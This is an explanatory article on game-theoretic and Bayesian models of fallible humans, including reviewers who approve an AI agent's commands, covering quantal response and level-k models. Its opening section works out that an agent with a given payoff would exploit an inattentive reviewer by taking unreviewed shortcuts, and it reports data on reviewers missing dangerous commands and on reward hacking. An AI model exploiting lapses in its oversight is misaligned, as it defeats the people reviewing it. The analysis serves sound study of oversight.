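# Modelling overseers, partners and opponents who make mistakes

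## What a model of a fallible counterpart is for

An error model gives the probability of each choice a decision-maker may make, given what that decision-maker wants and knows. Decision theory and game theory developed largely without one. They usually assume that people know their goals, foresee the consequences of every option and carry out their choices without error. This idealisation is harmless for many questions, but it causes problems when an artificial agent has to deal with actual people, who misclick, lose track of long plans, act on outdated information and have persistent biases. If the agent assumes that every choice is exactly what the person wanted, it will learn the wrong goals, and if it expects perfect play, it will prepare for moves that people never make.

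An agent's counterpart is any decision-maker whose choices affect the agent's results. It may be a partner in a joint task, an opponent in a game, or an overseer, which is a person or system that evaluates, instructs or can stop the agent.

### A reviewer and an agent

Suppose a software agent runs commands on a company's servers, and a reviewer approves or rejects each command before it runs (an arrangement known as deferral). The agent and the reviewer each have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available choice in every situation. A reviewer who approves 95% of harmless commands and 10% of harmful ones has a policy, even if they couldn't write it down.

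Comparing policies takes a utility, a number for each outcome that measures how much a party wants it. Suppose the agent can do a job by a quick route or a careful one. The careful route always gets approval and is worth 6 to the agent. The quick route is worth 10 if it goes through and −2 if the reviewer rejects it, since the time is gone. The expected value of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by probability:

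expected value = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

The quick route is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8 against a reviewer who approves it nine times in ten, so the agent should take it. Against a reviewer who approves it half the time, it is worth 4, and the agent should be careful. A best response is a policy that does best against a given policy of the counterpart. Here the best response changes at an approval rate of two in three, so the right choice depends on how often the reviewer approves the quick route.

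The reviewer also has a choice, between reading a command properly and skimming it. Suppose reading lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1 and always catches the quick route, while skimming leaves the payoff unchanged and lets everything through. A careful job adds 5, a quick job that goes through subtracts 5, and a rejected job adds nothing. If the agent is always careful, the reviewer does better to skim. If the reviewer skims, the agent does better to be quick, but then the reviewer should read, and then the agent should be careful, which restarts the cycle. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has exactly one, in which the reviewer reads a third of the commands, picked at random, and the agent takes the quick route one time in five. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*,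 a monograph on the links between game theory and machine learning, warns against treating an equilibrium as a forecast. An equilibrium is a consistency condition, and two learning parties are not guaranteed to reach it.

A fallible reviewer may never reach the equilibrium. Against a reviewer who reads only one command in ten, the agent's equilibrium policy earns 6.56 a job, while always taking the quick route earns 8.8. The definition of a best response therefore has the uncomfortable consequence that an agent with this utility should exploit the reviewer's inattention.

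Much therefore depends on what the two parties want. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a version in which their interests largely coincide. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. A correction can happen only if the agent asks and the human oversees. An overseer can be worth asking even when quite bad at the job. In one simulation, the human knew nothing about the task and picked at random among moves that avoided lava. The agent still learned to ask near the lava, the human learned to oversee there, and the agent finished its task without a safety violation.

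One more tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which an observation should shift a belief. For a goal and a choice:

P(goal | choice) = P(choice | goal) × P(goal) / P(choice)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before the observation, and P(choice) is the overall probability of that choice across all the goals considered. The other term on the right, P(choice | goal), is the error model. Suppose the reviewer rejects a command that deletes old log files, and the agent started with even odds on whether the reviewer wants the logs kept. If a reviewer who wants them kept rejects 90% of such commands, and one who does not care rejects 10% by accident, the rejection raises the probability that the reviewer wants the logs kept from 50% to 90%. If the reviewer is tired and the rates are 70% and 30%, the same rejection raises it only to 70%.

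### Four sources of wrong choices

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists false beliefs, missing knowledge, failure to plan ahead and unintended acts among the ways people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) adds stable biases. This gives four sources of error, counting false beliefs and missing knowledge as one, and each leaves its own pattern in a reviewer's record.

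The simplest kind of mistake is a slip, such as when a reviewer means to reject a command but hits approve. Slips can happen on easy commands as well as hard ones, and if the agent submits the same command again, the reviewer usually gives the right verdict. Alanqary and colleagues give slips the same probability at every step. Softmax choice, a common alternative, makes serious slips rarer than minor ones.

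A reviewer who thinks only one step ahead will judge short chains of consequences well and consistently misjudge long ones. Such a reviewer may approve renaming a folder without seeing that the nightly clean-up job will delete everything that carries the new name. Alanqary and colleagues tested whether onlookers can recognise this kind of mistake. In their maze puzzle, a player wants a gem behind locked doors, and each key works once. The player uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the others it needs, and gets stuck at the second. Human observers named red as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it. A model that assumed perfect planning plus occasional slips shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. A model with a limited planning budget matched the human guesses well,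 with a correlation of 0.87 over all 16 scenes. Where the only mistakes were stray steps, though, the models with slips alone matched them slightly better.

Suppose instead that the reviewer wrongly believes a certain folder has a backup. The wrong approvals then cover only the commands that touch that folder, all of them, and stop when somebody corrects the reviewer. But an observer can mistake a false belief for a preference. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who takes a roundabout path and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The walker may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop had closed.

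A bias is a tendency to err that persists even when the reviewer can see the facts and has time to think. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyses 4,551 judgments by language models acting as overseers on compliance tasks, where the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Elaborate accounts of procedure led susceptible models to confidently reject correct work. Adding one label removed part of the effect, so that part behaves more like missing information, but the rest persisted. An accuracy score alone does not reveal this tendency to reject, because the accounts changed the models' threshold for rejecting work, not their ability to tell good work from bad.

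Sorting a real record is harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for almost exactly this kind of reviewer, people approving commands one at a time in the company's coding agent. They approved 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share who did so was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

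An error rate of 86% is too high to be explained by occasional slips, and the danger was visible on the screen. The likeliest explanation is a habit of approving that deepens with repetition. Claude Code's users are also more careful with some requests than others, since they reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of single commands. A model of these people's errors has to depend on what the agent asks them and how often it has already asked. These figures should be read with caution because the testers worked in a sandbox with nothing of their own at stake, and because Anthropic published the figures to support an automated check that has since replaced command-by-command approval as the default on most of its subscription plans.

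A reviewer's confidence does not reliably show which errors remain. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the work of a computer-using agent missed small but consequential errors in a wordy list of its steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

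The most important distinction here is between random and systematic error, two terms from metrology, the science of measurement. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the field's terms, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, and the JCGM notes that one can correct for it once it is known. Slips are random, while false beliefs, short planning and bias are mostly systematic because the same kind of case brings the same mistake. Fatigue that builds over a session is also systematic, since it varies predictably.

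The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the mean squared error of a set of judgments is the square of their bias plus the square of their noise. If reviewers estimate how many minutes of downtime a command will cause, and their guesses are on average 3 minutes too low with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, their mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Averaging four independent estimates cuts the 16 to 4, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.16, but neither reduces the 9 that comes from bias.

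Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on who faces it. Kahneman is mainly interested in variation between people, such as judges who give one month, one year or seven years for the same crime. Each judge may be perfectly consistent, but the sentence is still a matter of luck for a defendant who could come before any of them. An agent that always answers to the same judge faces a systematic error instead.

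Bayes' rule does not correct a wrong assumption about how the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer rejects every command that contains the word "delete", whatever they want done with the logs. Those rejections then carry no information about the logs, and the right probability stays at 50%. An agent that assumes the 90% and 10% rates from before will go to 90% after one rejection, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three, becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. This mismatch between the assumed error model and the counterpart's real behaviour is called misspecification. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), treating an irrational person as merely noisy sometimes gave such poor results that the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its starting beliefs. Getting just the type of irrationality right improved the results significantly.

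### Running the model backwards and forwards

An error model predicts choices from goals. An agent can also use it in reverse, applying Bayes' rule to infer the goal behind a choice it has seen. When the goal is a reward function, which scores outcomes, researchers call this reward inference. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. To an agent that assumes the student plans well, this behaviour suggests a preference for losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it. An agent that allows for people's usual optimism about how long things take could infer instead that the student wanted to finish on time.

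To predict a counterpart, the agent runs the model forwards. It starts from what it believes about the counterpart's goal, works out the probability of each next choice, and best responds. The reviewer who rejects anything containing "delete" is very easy to predict, even if the agent doesn't know the reason for the rejections. Interpretation requires finding that reason, and the record may not be enough to identify it. Shah and colleagues treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planning method, and they repeat a short proof that any goal can be paired with some planning method that yields the observed behaviour. Even unlimited data therefore cannot be used to tell which pair is correct. The learner needs a further assumption, for instance that the person is close to competent, or that the learner already knows the person's goal in some other tasks.

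The two uses differ mainly in what happens after the agent draws its conclusion. Recorded feedback is fixed by the time a learner reads it, so misreading last month's approvals doesn't change them. A live counterpart can react. The agent that notices a reviewer reading one command in ten, and switches permanently to the quick route, earns 8.8 a job until the breakages accumulate. Then the reviewer starts reading everything, and the same policy earns −2. The agent's prediction was accurate, but acting on it made it false. According to Garrido-Merchán, a learner may treat other parties as part of a fixed environment while their policies stay frozen, but not once they are learning too.

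Even a fixed record can come from a person who had the learner in mind. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine someone showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is merely walking is equally likely to take either, but a person who is teaching always takes the grass, because only that shows the robot that grass is allowed. So a walk on the pavement is weak evidence of a ban from a walker and strong evidence from a teacher.

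### When training changes what the evaluator sees

Training over many rounds makes the distinction between a fixed record and a live counterpart less clear. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces pairs of answers, people mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to score answers as those people would. Further training then pushes the language model towards high scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the model's answers drift away from the ones people judged, while the recorded preferences stay the same. Scores keep rising, but quality as a human would judge it stalls or falls. Even unlimited data of the original kind may not fix this, because the reward model that best fits the early answers is in general not the one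 that best fits the later ones. The paper's remedy keeps the original preferences but gives more weight to comparisons between answers that the current model is more likely to give.

The same loop occurs outside language models. A bank that predicts a default may charge more interest, which makes the default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions that influence their own outcomes "performative". The common response is to retrain on the new data, but deploying the new model shifts the data again, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The bank would like an equilibrium, a model that is optimal for the data its own use produces.

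Evaluating a language model tends to get harder as the model improves. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) observes that training brings a model's candidate answers closer together in quality, and that automated evaluators are less reliable on such fine comparisons. An evaluator's error rate can therefore rise even if the evaluator stays the same. The paper's method updates the evaluator and the model together each round, which keeps the evaluator from becoming outdated. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if the two adapt too closely to each other, with nothing outside the loop to check them, both can settle on the same shortcut and lose the intended goal.

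## Random mistakes in choice, from trembles to quantal response

Slips were the first of the four sources of error to enter game theory. The economist Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, used them to rule out Nash equilibria that depend on empty threats, a purpose that had little to do with describing people.

### Trembling hands

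Suppose a firm is thinking of entering a market that an incumbent has to itself. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, a lecture on finite games, uses these payoffs, with the incumbent's first:

| | Entrant stays out | Entrant enters |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent plans to fight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Incumbent plans to yield | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the incumbent plans to yield, the entrant should enter, and yielding is then the incumbent's best response, so this is an equilibrium. If the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant should stay out, and this is also an equilibrium. An incumbent who actually faced an entrant would get 0 from fighting and 2 from yielding, but the plan to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent never has to carry it out.

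Suppose the entrant trembles, meaning that it enters by mistake one time in a hundred when it intends to stay out. A plan to fight then earns the incumbent 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97, and a plan to yield earns 2.99. However small the chance of a tremble, the incumbent does better to drop its threat and yield. In Selten's account, every player has some small chance of trembling at every decision, trembles are independent, and a tremble can lead to any available action. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of such games as the chance of a tremble shrinks to zero. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

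The definition has a loophole, because an equilibrium only has to survive some pattern of trembles, even an implausible one. Weibull gives the entrant a third option, a "dumb" strategy that loses the entrant 2 if the incumbent fights and 1 if the incumbent yields. No sensible entrant would choose it, but the incumbent gets 2 from fighting it and only 1 from yielding to it. If the entrant is more than twice as likely to slip into the dumb strategy as into ordinary entry, the incumbent does better to fight. Adding the dumb strategy therefore makes the empty threat part of a perfect equilibrium.

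Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, closed this loophole by ranking mistakes. In a proper equilibrium, if one mistake leaves a player worse off than another, its probability must be at most ε times the other's, where ε again shrinks to zero. Against an incumbent who fights, ordinary entry gives the entrant 0 and the dumb strategy gives −2, so the entrant must play the dumb strategy by mistake far less often than ordinary entry. The incumbent then does better to yield, so only the equilibrium with entry is proper. Myerson proved that proper equilibria always exist and are a subset of the perfect ones.

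Kleppe, Borm and Hendrikx (2012), in *A strategic foundation for proper equilibrium*, object that Myerson's thought experiment doesn't explain why mistakes that lose a player more should be rarer, and they try to find an explanation in the players' own strategic choices. For an agent with a real reviewer, the more practical problem is that both definitions send the error rate to zero. They identify which equilibria can withstand a vanishing amount of error, which doesn't help with a reviewer who gets one command in ten wrong.

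### Softmax choice

Softmax choice keeps Myerson's idea that costly mistakes are rarer and attaches actual rates to it. If option i has value v(i), then

P(i) = exp(λ × v(i)) / sum over all options k of exp(λ × v(k))

The precision λ sets how reliably the chooser picks the best option. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the best option's probability approaches 1. With two options, the probabilities at a given λ depend only on the gap between the options' values. The table compares a softmax chooser at λ = 1 with one who picks the wrong option 5% of the time whatever the stakes.

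| Value gap | Softmax picks the better option | Constant 5% tremble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

The two models agree only when the gap is about 3. The difference matters a great deal when an agent uses them to infer what a reviewer wants from what the reviewer chooses. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a reviewer wants a command run or blocked, and the gap is 10 either way. A single approval multiplies the odds that the reviewer wants it run by about 22,000 under softmax, but only by 19 under the constant tremble. If the reviewer really does misclick one time in twenty, the softmax agent treats a misclick as near-proof of what the reviewer wants, and it is most overconfident when the stakes are highest.

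The formula has two well-known origins. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in the 1950s from an axiom about choice: the ratio between the chances of two options should not depend on what else is on the menu. The economist Daniel McFadden later built the statistical version on random utility. In that account the chooser always takes the option that looks best, but sees each value with an error, so that option i appears to be worth v(i) + e(i). The errors are independent, and each follows an extreme value (or Gumbel) distribution, for which

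P(e ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−λx))

Option i wins if, for every other option k, the error e(k) is below e(i) + v(i) − v(k). To get the probability, fix e(i) at some value x, multiply together the chances that each rival falls short, weight the product by the density of x and integrate over x. Substituting t = exp(−λx) makes the integral easy:

P(i) = integral from 0 to infinity of exp(−t × S) dt = 1/S, where S = sum over all k of exp(λ × (v(k) − v(i)))

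and 1/S is the softmax formula. The extreme value distribution is there mostly for convenience. Other bell-shaped errors give similar curves without the neat algebra.

The derivation doesn't specify what the error term represents. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, say it may be a real miscalculation or something the chooser cares about that the modeller left out. Both readings predict the same choices, but an agent trying to help should correct a miscalculation and respect an unmodelled preference.

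The size of λ depends on the unit in which values are measured. Only the product of λ and the value enters the formula, so a λ of 5 with values in dollars is equivalent to a λ of 0.05 with values in cents. If all the stakes double and λ stays the same, the model predicts fewer mistakes.

### When both players make mistakes

In a game the values themselves depend on what the other players do, and the other players make mistakes too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, put the two together. Each player makes softmax errors, expects the others to make them, and is right about how often. The result is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. ("Quantal" is the statisticians' word for a choice among separate options.) For every player i and action j,

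P(i, j) = exp(λ × U(i, j)) / sum over actions k of exp(λ × U(i, k))

where U(i, j) is the expected payoff of action j given the other players' probabilities. Those probabilities come from equations of the same form, so a solution has to satisfy all the equations at once. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists, and that as the errors vanish it approaches a Nash equilibrium.

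A matching-pennies game shows what the equations do. The row player picks Top or Bottom while the column player picks Left or Right. These payoffs, in cents with the row player's first, come from an experiment by Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

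If the row player chooses Top with probability p and the column player chooses Left with probability q, then on average Top pays the row player 3.2q − 0.4 dollars more than Bottom, and Left pays the column player 0.4 − 0.8p dollars more than Right. In a Nash equilibrium both differences must be zero, because otherwise one of the players would stop mixing, so q = 1/8 and p = 1/2. The $3.20 prize doesn't affect how often the row player should choose Top, because the row player's mix has to keep the column player indifferent, and the column player's payoffs are the ordinary ones. Most people find this hard to believe, and they don't play that way.

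The QRE equations are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (3.2q − 0.4)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (0.4 − 0.8p)))

With λ = 5, a guess of p = 0.75 gives q = 0.27, and putting that q into the equation for p gives 0.91, which is above the guess. A guess of 0.9 gives 0.67, which is below it. Narrowing the range between the two guesses leads to p = 0.818 and q = 0.219, where the result equals the guess. This is the only solution, because p rises with q while q falls with p.

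Goeree and Holt ran this game once with paid students, along with a symmetric version (80 cents in place of 320) and a "reversed" version (44 cents). The QRE columns here come from solving the equations at λ = 5.

| Row player's payoff at Top, Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Top: QRE | Left: Nash | Left: observed | Left: QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
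| 320 | 50% | 96% | 82% | 12.5% | 16% | 22% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 36% | 91% | 80% | 64% |

Nash equilibrium predicts play well in the symmetric game but predicts the row player's choices badly in the other two. QRE shifts the prediction for the row player in the right direction in both. In the 320 game, mistakes lead the column player to choose Left more than one time in eight, which makes the $3.20 prize more likely, so the row player chooses Top more often. But the shifts are too small. No single λ shared by both players takes Top above about 85% in the 320 game or below about 35% in the 44 game. Goeree and Holt report that the anomaly persists when people play such games repeatedly, so inexperience isn't the only cause.

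These are random errors in the sense of the previous section, and with a fixed task they would average out. In a game they don't, because the other player responds to them. The traveller's dilemma shows how large the effect can be. Two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. Each player does better by slightly undercutting the other, so with perfect reasoning both end up at 180, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 180, close to 80% of Goeree and Holt's subjects did claim 180. With a penalty of 5, about the same share claimed 300. When claiming too much costs only 5, some people will do it, and that raises the expected payoff of high claims for everybody else. In an earlier repeated version, with claims from 80 to 200, claims in the last rounds averaged 195 with a penalty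 of 5 and 81 with a penalty of 80. A softmax equilibrium came close to the distribution of claims in the last five rounds.

For one-shot games, Goeree and Holt also consider explanations that drop the equilibrium assumption and instead limit how many steps of "what will they think I'll do" a person can follow. QRE is a demanding assumption in these games because it requires players who can't reliably pick the better of two options to know everyone else's exact error rates.

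### Can any data contradict it?

QRE fitted so many experiments that Haile and colleagues asked whether any pattern of play could fail to fit it. They proved that if the modeller can choose the error distribution freely, QRE can fit any pattern of play in any finite game, provided every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions.

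The construction is simple for two options. Suppose option A is worth 1 less than option B. The chooser sees B's value correctly, but sees A's value with an error of +1.5 in 96% of cases and −36 in the other 4%. The error averages zero, since 0.96 × 1.5 and 0.04 × 36 are both 1.44, but the chooser takes the worse option 96% of the time. Adjusting the percentages can produce any choice rate.

A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the assumptions about the errors rule out some behaviour. A second consequence matters more for agents that learn from people. If known payoffs don't restrict behaviour, these agents can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann reach the same conclusion with a different argument, a proof that any goal can be paired with some planning method, which Shah and colleagues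 repeat.

In practice researchers nearly always use softmax, which does rule out some behaviour. How much it rules out depends on details such as whether the players must share the same λ. A common λ cannot reproduce the 96% and 16% in the 320 game. Separate values of about 28 for the row player and 4.5 for the column player match both figures exactly, but this uses two free parameters to fit two observations. Haile and colleagues mention a study of similar games by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, who also found that a common λ failed and then proposed separate ones.

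Goeree, Holt and Palfrey replied to an early draft of the critique by proposing "regular" QRE, which drops the explicit error distribution and puts four conditions on the choice probabilities. Every action must have a positive probability, and probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs. Raising one action's expected payoff, with the rest fixed, must make that action more likely (responsiveness). Actions with higher expected payoffs must also be more likely than actions with lower ones (monotonicity), which excludes the chooser who takes the worse option 96% of the time.

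Under these conditions, QRE again rules out many outcomes, as the 320 game shows. Top is the better action only if Left is played with probability above 12.5%, and Left is the better action only if Top is played with probability below 50%. If Top were below 50%, Left would be better and so above 50%. That would make Top better and put it above 50%, a contradiction. Working through the other cases shows that every regular QRE has Top at 50% or more and Left between 12.5% and 50%. That region covers less than a fifth of all possible outcomes, and the observed 96% and 16% fall inside it. The observed 8% and 80% in the 44 game also fall inside that game's permitted region, which is about as small. The book chapter *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses an asymmetric matching-pennies game to make the same point, that QRE restricts the data strongly even without a formula for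 the errors. The experiment therefore supports the qualitative claim that people respond to payoffs noisily and allow for noise in others, but it counts against the specific formula with one λ.

Monotonicity strengthens the earlier argument that occasional slips cannot explain why 86% of Claude Code testers let a dangerous command through. With two options, a softmax chooser at any λ picks the one it values less at most half the time. Softmax could therefore fit those testers only if they valued getting through the study more than blocking the command.

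Tests that compare games are harder to pass, because the modeller has to say how errors carry over from one game to the next. Haile and colleagues report mixed results. One distribution of errors explained how claims respond to the penalty in the traveller's dilemma, but a formal test on auctions rejected a fixed distribution. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the range of games they analysed, though they also wrote that QRE almost always gets the direction of departures from Nash right. Other studies found that the best-fitting errors change as players gain experience. Adding another factor to QRE can help. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) added risk aversion and got a very good fit across a variety of these games, with stable estimates of how much people dislike risk. Still, an agent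 that has measured a reviewer's λ on low-stakes commands has little reason to trust that number on high-stakes ones.

### The duplicate-option problem

Luce's axiom implies that adding a duplicate of one option makes the other options less likely to be chosen, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960. If a reviewer is indifferent between approving and rejecting a command, softmax gives each a 50% chance. If the software then adds a third button, "reject and log", which the reviewer considers as good as plain rejection, softmax gives each button a third, and the chance of approval drops to 33%. A real reviewer would presumably still approve half the time and split the rejections between the two buttons.

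In the formula, n copies of an option have the same effect as one copy whose value is higher by ln(n)/λ. At λ = 1, a thousand trivially different versions of a bad plan together get as much probability as one plan worth 6.9 more. This is a serious problem when the options are whole plans or sentences, because almost any of them can be varied slightly without changing anything that matters.

It also distorts inference. If the reviewer with three buttons approves 50% of the time and presses each reject button 25% of the time, an agent that assumes softmax at λ = 1 will conclude that approving is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than rejecting. The reviewer has no such preference, and the agent infers one only because there are two buttons for rejecting and one for approving.

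The random-utility derivation assumed independent errors, but someone who overrates "reject" will overrate "reject and log" by about the same amount. One remedy is to let similar options share part of their error. Nested logit, a standard model of this type, sorts options into groups and allows correlated errors within each group. The modeller then has to decide which options count as similar. Haile and colleagues also note that nested logit in general violates monotonicity, the condition most responsible for making QRE testable. Suppose rejecting is better than approving by 0.1 at λ = 1. A reviewer who treats the two reject buttons as one option will reject 52.5% of the time, or about 26% for each button, and approve 47.5% of the time. Approval is then the most common single choice, even though it is the worse option.

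Splitting the decision into steps also changes the predicted probabilities. If the reviewer first chooses between approving and rejecting, and then whether to log, softmax at each step gives 50%, 25% and 25%. McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends their theory to games with several moves by applying softmax separately at each decision point. The extended theory predicts different play in games that classical theory treats as equivalent, so λ is meaningful only once the modeller has defined what counts as one decision.

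### Learning agents that settle on a quantal response equilibrium

Many reinforcement learning agents use softmax by design. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Entropy measures the variety, and a temperature sets the size of the bonus. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, restate the standard result that connects this to QRE: the policy that maximises

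expected payoff + (1/λ) × entropy

is softmax with precision λ. The temperature is therefore 1/λ. Now let two such agents train against each other at a fixed temperature. If their policies stop changing, each is a softmax response to the other, and that is the definition of a QRE. Garrido-Merchán pairs QRE in the same way with the soft Bellman operator, the rule by which maximum-entropy agents update their estimates of long-run value.

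Agents who keep responding to each other do not always converge. In the 320 game at λ = 5, if each agent in turn switches fully to its softmax response, starting from p = 0.85, close to the equilibrium at 0.818, the swings grow until the row agent alternates indefinitely between playing Top 48% and 99.8% of the time. If each agent moves only a tenth of the way towards its response at every step, they converge.

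Raising λ during training brings the fixed point closer to a Nash equilibrium, but it also makes each response more sensitive to small differences in payoff. Gonzales and colleagues treat that sensitivity as a reason to stop short of Nash, because learning agents only have estimates of their payoffs, and an arbitrarily small error in an estimate can make the selected Nash equilibrium change abruptly. Their agents, which combine softmax-style responses with risk aversion, performed competitively with the partners they had trained with. With unfamiliar partners they were substantially more robust than agents trained towards Nash equilibria, though the gain can't be credited to softmax alone because the agents were also risk-averse. The designer sets λ for these agents, so it is known. When the opponent is a person and only the person errs, the agent has to estimate λ and then work out how to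 respond. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) shows that working out the response is a different and computationally harder problem than finding a QRE.

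## Limited depth of reasoning, and what language models assume about people

Quantal response equilibrium requires players to know everyone else's exact error rates. Level-k models assume much less. Each player reasons about "what will they think I'll do" for a few steps and then stops, regardless of how many steps the others take. The resulting mistakes are mostly systematic, because someone who thinks one step ahead makes the same kind of mistake whenever two steps are needed.

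### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the standard example, several players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so it never makes sense to guess above 66.7. If everyone sees this, the average can't exceed 66.7, and nobody should guess above 44.4. Repeating the argument eliminates every number except 0, which is the only equilibrium.

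A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k.

The economist Rosemarie Nagel ran this game with real players in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Their first guesses averaged 36.7, which made the winning number about 24.5. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have been further from that number than a level-1 player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that most human guesses fall between about 22 and 33, with a smaller cluster at 50 and above.

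Level-k also does well on the matching-pennies games in which quantal response equilibrium with a single λ fell short. In the version with the $3.20 prize, level-0 players choose each option half the time. Against them, Top pays the row player $1.20 more than Bottom, so a level-1 row player picks Top. A level-1 column player is indifferent, and in the standard model indifferent players choose at random. A level-2 row player therefore also picks Top, while a level-2 column player expects Top and picks Right. If 8% of the players are at level 0, 24% at level 1 and 68% at level 2, the model gives exactly the 96% Top and 16% Left that Goeree and Holt observed.

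Fitting two numbers with two free shares proves nothing, but the same shares also make predictions for the other two versions of the game:

| Row player's payoff at Top, Left | Top: level-k | Top: observed | Left: level-k | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 (used for fitting) | 96% | 96% | 16% | 16% |
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 44 | 4% | 8% | 84% | 80% |

With about 25 players in each role, each prediction for the 44 game is off by one player. But this is one small experiment, and larger comparisons are less one-sided.

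### Cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k

Level-k players hold a strange belief, since each is certain that everyone else thinks exactly one step less. A level-10 player would guess 0.9 and lose to nearly everybody. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Camerer, Ho and Chong instead let each player face a mixture of all the lower levels. Players get the relative sizes of those groups right, but don't imagine that anyone thinks as far as they do. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution:

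share of players at level m = exp(−τ) × τ^m / m!

Here τ is the average number of steps, and the three economists recommended setting it to 1.5. That puts 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and the rest higher. In the guessing game, a level-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are level 0 and 60% are level 1, expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. Players at higher levels guess lower but stay well above the equilibrium, because they know that others reason through fewer steps. None guesses below about 22.3, since even a player who knew the whole distribution would expect an average of 33.5.

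Neither model makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff rarer than mistakes that lose little. In 1994, Stahl and Wilson had already proposed a model that does, now usually called quantal level-k. Its level-1 and level-2 players choose by softmax, and each level has its own λ. Level-2 players know that level-1 players make errors but may be wrong about how often.

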